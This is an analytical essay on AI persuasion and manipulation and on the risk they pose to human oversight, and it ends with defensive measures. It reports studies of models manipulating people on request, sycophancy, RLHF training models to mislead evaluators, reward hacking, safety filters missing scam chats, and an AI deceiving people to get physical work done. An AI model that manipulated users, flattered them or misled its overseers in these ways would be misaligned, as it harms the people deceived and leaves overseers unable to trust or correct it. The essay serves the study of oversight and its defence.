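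When the researchers asked the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one. When they gave it a hidden goal without asking for these tactics, 8.8% of replies still did. But Google DeepMind (2026) describes the experiments as simulated misuse, so neither figure measures how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use.

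More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, the model was more persuasive than the cards, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. The model had its strongest effects on investment decisions, where it also made people more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. It was weakest on health, where it strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did when it wasn't told to manipulate, perhaps because the health cards took the form of reviews and were unusually persuasive.

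People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The experiments show that a leading model will manipulate people on request, but they don't show that manipulation works better than ordinary argument. Crude tactics may fail because they aren't adapted to the listener. An appeal to fear might work on one person and annoy another, and telling such people apart is the social skill that AI has shown least. Models that understood individuals better could manipulate them more effectively, even if the models' general arguments did not improve.

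### Scams and emotional dependence

Fraud can succeed even when very few people respond. Suppose a scammer messages a million people, one in a thousand replies, and one in a hundred of those who reply loses $50,000. The scammer would make $500,000 from just ten victims, while a political campaign that persuaded only ten people would have failed.

In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds a close relationship with the victim by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, which is mostly conversation. The interviews indicated that scam groups already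 used language models widely.

The researchers also tested how well AI can build trust. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. That gap is only about six people, and the experiment covered building trust, not stealing money. Still, the result suggests that AI's social ability extends beyond a single conversation.

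Automation could reduce the demand for forced labor, but it could also increase the number of scam victims. Scammers now drop people who seem too poor or too wary, because winning someone's trust takes so much work. If automation removed nearly all of that work, they could pursue almost anyone. We can't tell from the interviews how much money AI has already helped criminals steal.

Emotionally dependent users are also vulnerable, because a chatbot they confide in already has their attention and a lot of information about them. There is little direct evidence on how easily it could manipulate them. In the experiment with covert persuasion, users who trusted the chatbot more beforehand changed their views somewhat more, but the difference could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or romance.

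Lawsuits against chatbot companies allege much worse harm, including chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. Even if the allegations are true, individual cases can't show how common such harm is. Such harm also doesn't require manipulation, since a chatbot could hurt a distressed person by agreeing with everything they say, without steering them toward any goal.

### Getting physical work done without hands

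An AI system without a body can get physical work done by paying, asking or deceiving someone. To get a package from a locker to an office, for example, an AI agent could hire a courier online, ask its user to carry the package, or falsely tell a receptionist that the owner is ill and needs help. Hiring a courier takes little more than money and clear instructions, so even an AI with poor social skills could do it.

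Social ability matters more when people have a reason to refuse. Suppose each person has a 46% chance of agreeing, the rate in the scam experiment. An AI that could use any helper would need to ask about two people on average. But a plan that needed five particular people to agree, each deciding independently, would succeed only about 2% of the time. People can also ask questions, change their minds or call the police, which makes large secret plans difficult.

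Capable robots would weaken this protection, because an AI that controlled them could act without anyone's agreement. They could also make AI more persuasive. A home-care robot would see how its owner lives and talk to them in person every day, so it might learn about fears and habits that the owner would never type into a chatbot. Robots would make less difference to mass persuasion, since AI can already talk to millions of people cheaply.

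### Laws and company thresholds

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI practices that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would plausibly cover a chatbot that pressured the widow into losing her savings. It is less clear whether it would cover a slight shift in millions of people's opinions, where the harm to each person is small. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such small harms could add up to a large one for society.

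A voluntary EU code of practice also calls for developers of the most capable general models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Companies have treated this risk differently. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

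OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for further research under the framework.

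Evidence for lasting mass persuasion is weak, which gives OpenAI's decision some support. But OpenAI's criteria fit some harms poorly. Even if an opinion fades within months, an election result or the loss of someone's savings can be very hard to reverse.

Harmful manipulation has since returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which lists it among four major risks to meet the EU code and California law. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls the approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

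Google, by contrast, announced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before public release.

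Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It also found that the model was below the level that would trigger a closer review. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds for less extreme harm in some areas, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

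Monitoring is also difficult. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, including one from OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. Each message, such as a question about someone's day, looks harmless by itself. A company might catch more by looking for patterns across an account, such as dozens of similar romances at once, but it can't do this when criminals run an open model on their own computers.

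Covert political persuasion by a chatbot company should be easier to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political.

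## What would it mean for human oversight, and by when?

When people know little about a subject and never learn the right answer, AI can already persuade them of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Much of AI oversight happens in roughly those conditions. AI systems also still need people for most physical work, which gives people leverage that doesn't depend on their judgment, but better robots would weaken it. Forecasters have estimated dates for general AI and for robots, but none of the prominent forecasts covers which check will fail first, people's judgment or AI's need for their labor.

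### What overseers can see for themselves

People oversee AI mainly by judging its output. Paid raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train the next version on those choices. A doctor reads a model's reasons before accepting its diagnosis, and an engineer reads an AI agent's plan before approving it. In each case, the AI wrote most of the evidence the person relies on.

Some jobs leave a result that anyone can inspect. If a robot was supposed to load the dishwasher, its owner can open the door and check, however well written the robot's report is. But suppose a town council asks a model whether to close a school. The effects may take ten years to show, and until then the only sign that the advice was good is that the councillors found it convincing. A system that gets better at convincing councillors will therefore seem to give better advice, whether or not the advice has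 improved.

Most work falls between the two. Engineers can run a program, but their tests catch only the faults they thought to test for. Physical work can hide faults too. Anyone can see that a wall is up, but they can't see whether the wiring behind it is safe.

### Approval without correctness

Training AI on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of ratings collected by Anthropic. Agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and raters sometimes chose well-written flattery over a correct answer.

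*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so a company that trains its models on user satisfaction may be training them to flatter.

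The models in that study included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. Results also depend on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of giving in to users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on a test that includes taking their side in personal conflicts.

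A 2024 experiment showed that training a model on human approval can also make raters worse at judging its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and earned more if they judged correctly. After the model was trained, they approved 6 percentage points more of its answers, though hardly any more were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and they were often confident in accepting them. With more time they would surely have caught more errors, but real overseers are often in a hurry too.

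Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

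| Students who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question (%) | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, and told the answers | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure, and not told | 90 | 89 |
| Confident and correct, and told the answers | 67 | 21 |
| Confident and correct, and not told | 38 | 48 |

Students who never learned the answers trusted an assistant that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right. In the last two rows, the assistant argued for a wrong answer to students who were about 95% sure of the right one. After giving four wrong answers in a row, it still persuaded nearly half of the students who got no feedback. This fits with people's failure to notice false claims in the persuasion contests.

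The conversations also made students more confident without making them more accurate. Among the unsure students who got feedback, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. These students could tell that the bad assistant was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them. An overseer needs to know which is true, because a system making honest mistakes may need only better training, while a misleading one may need to be switched off.

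The conversations lasted only about a minute, and the assistant had instructions to persuade, unlike most assistants. The students' knowledge also protected them somewhat. In their first conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

Asking an AI to explain itself can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, exactly half of which were correct. They accepted more answers, including wrong ones, when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterward. The share they accepted was closest to half when they saw reasons both for and against each answer.

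### Does it help to have two AIs argue?

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either system. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge who couldn't solve the problem would only have to follow the argument.

Debate seems to improve people's judgments, though not hugely. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The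 debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of COVID-19 claims, found the same pattern, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and none from a single adviser.

When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in the debates, unlike in the conversations with a single assistant. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

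People can't read a debate about every answer an AI gives, so companies would like weaker AI models to do much of the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved when they discussed a debate, but panels of seven copies of the same model did not.

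Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using scores from a weaker AI judge that didn't have the answers. The model soon learned to get higher scores while solving fewer problems. The team then added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers.

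However, the critic could exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers could detect this because the mathematics problems had known answers, unlike the council's question about the school.

Debate is also likely to help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games. Debate did best in that study, but every method worked less well as the overseen system got stronger.

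### Two dates

People can check AI by judging what it does and by refusing to do the physical work it depends on, such as replacing broken servers, repairing power lines and driving delivery trucks. Two dates therefore matter for oversight. The persuasion date is when AI can reliably sway the people who judge it. The robot date is when machines run by AI can do the physical work that now needs people.

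Each date will come sooner for some kinds of work than for others. A practical test for the persuasion date is whether overseers who have heard the AI's case approve wrong work about as often as right work. By this test, the date has already come for students who are unsure and get no feedback, because the assistant persuaded them of false answers as easily as true ones. It probably hasn't come for specialists who have plenty of time to check work in their own field. It hasn't fully come for political opinions either. AI beat the best human persuaders in the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, but about half the people who initially opposed a position still didn't support it afterward.

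A strict test for the robot date would be whether a data center and the power station that supplies it could run for a year with nobody on site. Warehouse robots can already pick items reliably, but general models can't yet insert a plug and are a long way from maintaining a power station. That could change quickly, since under Playground's faster projection general models will finish about nine in ten of its hardest robot tasks by late 2027.

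### Which check would be left?

If AI becomes able to persuade its overseers well before robots can do the physical work people do now, the remaining check on it will be its need for human labor. An AI system that had convinced its overseers of something false would still need technicians, drivers and builders to act on it, though it could probably sway some of them too.

Overseers are also least likely to notice a problem on their own if AI develops in this order, because people who have been talked into a wrong answer tend to feel well informed. Someone therefore has to measure how often overseers approve work that testers know is wrong. Company tests give only partial warning, because Google has set a capability threshold for manipulation but OpenAI has not.

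If the robot date comes first, people can still judge what AI is doing, but AI no longer depends on their cooperation. The main danger would be the people who control the robots. A government or company with enough robots could ignore a strike, or keep a power station running after its staff had walked out. Everyone else could see this clearly but have little power to stop it. People would get much better warning, though, because building robots in large numbers takes factories, materials and years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace they would make about a million in 2028, which would be hard to miss.

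If the two dates fall within a year or two of each other, both checks weaken before people can replace either. People would see the robots coming, but they would decide how to respond with advice from AI systems that could sway their judgment. A council might have to decide whether to approve an automated power station when its only practical way of assessing the plan was to ask another AI. I think this is the most dangerous of the three orders, and the rapid progress in robot control since September 2026 has made it more plausible.

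### What the forecasts cover

In the best-known forecast about persuasion, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would far surpass people at persuasion long before it did so in general intelligence, according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. The contests with debaters support his prediction for typed conversations with strangers. But he gave no date, and he was comparing persuasion with general intelligence, not with physical work. By October 2025 he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about it taking over on purpose, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

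Recent forecasts from AI companies are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported. Neither forecast includes a separate date for persuasion or robots.

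Expert panels expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run in April and May, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, said 2047. The survey defined AGI by jobs that are mainly non-physical, so AI could meet the definition even if no useful robots existed.

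The 2050 date is probably too late, because the experts in the same survey seem too cautious about near-term progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

As of mid-2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. According to Mantic, which reproduces the criteria, the system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, and must also be able to assemble a detailed model car with robotic hardware. Because the system must do both, the forecast is a date for whichever ability comes last, and it doesn't show which that will be. The conversation test also measures whether a system can pass for human, which is a different skill from changing a judge's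 mind.

Few forecasts are only about persuasion. In February 2025, ten people on Metaculus gave a 41% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" persuasion score for one of its systems by the end of the year. Two months later, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under that framework. The expert panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), forecasts that 15% of adults will use AI for companionship daily by 2030. That figure covers how many people will give AI the chance to influence them, not how well it will do so. Another of the panel's surveys, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered cybercrime and democratic backsliding, which persuasion could make worse.

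There are more forecasts about robots, and they vary widely. A Bank of America report forecasts that humanoids will unload trucks from about 2027 but reach homes only in the 2040s, according to Fortune (2026). Forecasters on Metaculus estimated in 2025 that companies would sell about 3.5 million humanoids for housework before 2031. The site's probability for a general-purpose robot before 2030 that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more skeptical about the economic effects, arguing that each technology that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

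These forecasts cover sales, prices and economic change, and selling a million towel-folding robots would not bring the robot date much closer. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, an undated outlook from a Swiss science foundation, comes closest to a direct comparison. It forecasts that major breakthroughs in robot hardware will take another 15 years and that human-robot interaction will mature twice as fast. But human-robot interaction here means how well robots work alongside people, so the outlook doesn't give a date for persuasion either.

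### Signs that would move the dates

| | Signs that it is closer | Signs that it is further off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion date | Specialists with hours to check still approve wrong work as often as right work | Debate or other tools keep judges accurate as models get stronger |
| | A single conversation changes minds for a year, not a few weeks | AI's advantage disappears when people get prompt feedback |
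| | AI predicts particular people much better than demographic profiles do | Years of personal data add little to its predictions |
| Robot date | General models insert plugs and handle laundry on real robots without new demonstrations | Precision tasks show no progress for another year |
| | Robots repair other robots, or run a warehouse shift with nobody on site | Robots still need a person nearby to reset them |
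| | Humanoid production keeps doubling every six months and buyers reorder | Production grows but most robots stay in demonstrations |

The test with specialists would be the most informative and is cheap to run. Researchers could give accountants or programmers a mixture of sound and faulty AI work, let them use their normal tools, and compare how often they approve each kind. Repeating this with every major model would let people track how close the persuasion date is.

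### Measures that help in any order

The most useful change is to check outcomes instead of explanations where possible. A company can run the code, weigh the shipment or send someone to look at the wiring. It can also start with steps it can reverse and delay full approval until it has checked the result. This protects against persuasive AI because a convincing explanation doesn't change whether the task was done, and against capable robots because it catches physical faults early.

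Overseers also need feedback on their judgments. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, telling confident students the right answers cut the always-wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21%. A company could do something similar by slipping cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue and telling the reviewer afterward how they did.

Developers can train AI explanations to help people decide correctly rather than to please them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with people judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Participants were right 50.2% of the time with no explanation, 51 to 55% with other kinds of AI explanation, and 63.8% with explanations trained on whether people got the answer right. An AI standing in for the participants scored 76.4% using ordinary explanations that barely helped real people, so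 companies should test such tools on people.

When an AI's advice matters a great deal, overseers can ask for the arguments on both sides and vote before discussing them. They should also keep enough trained staff to run essential equipment without AI, even after robots become cheaper. This costs money every year and will look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

Some decisions will never have a clear outcome to check, but overseers can still ask for related predictions that can be checked. Before the council votes on closing the school, it could ask the model to predict how much the closure will save next year and how many families will move away. If the model's predictions for the last three closures were badly wrong, the councillors will have a reason to doubt it, however convincing it sounds.
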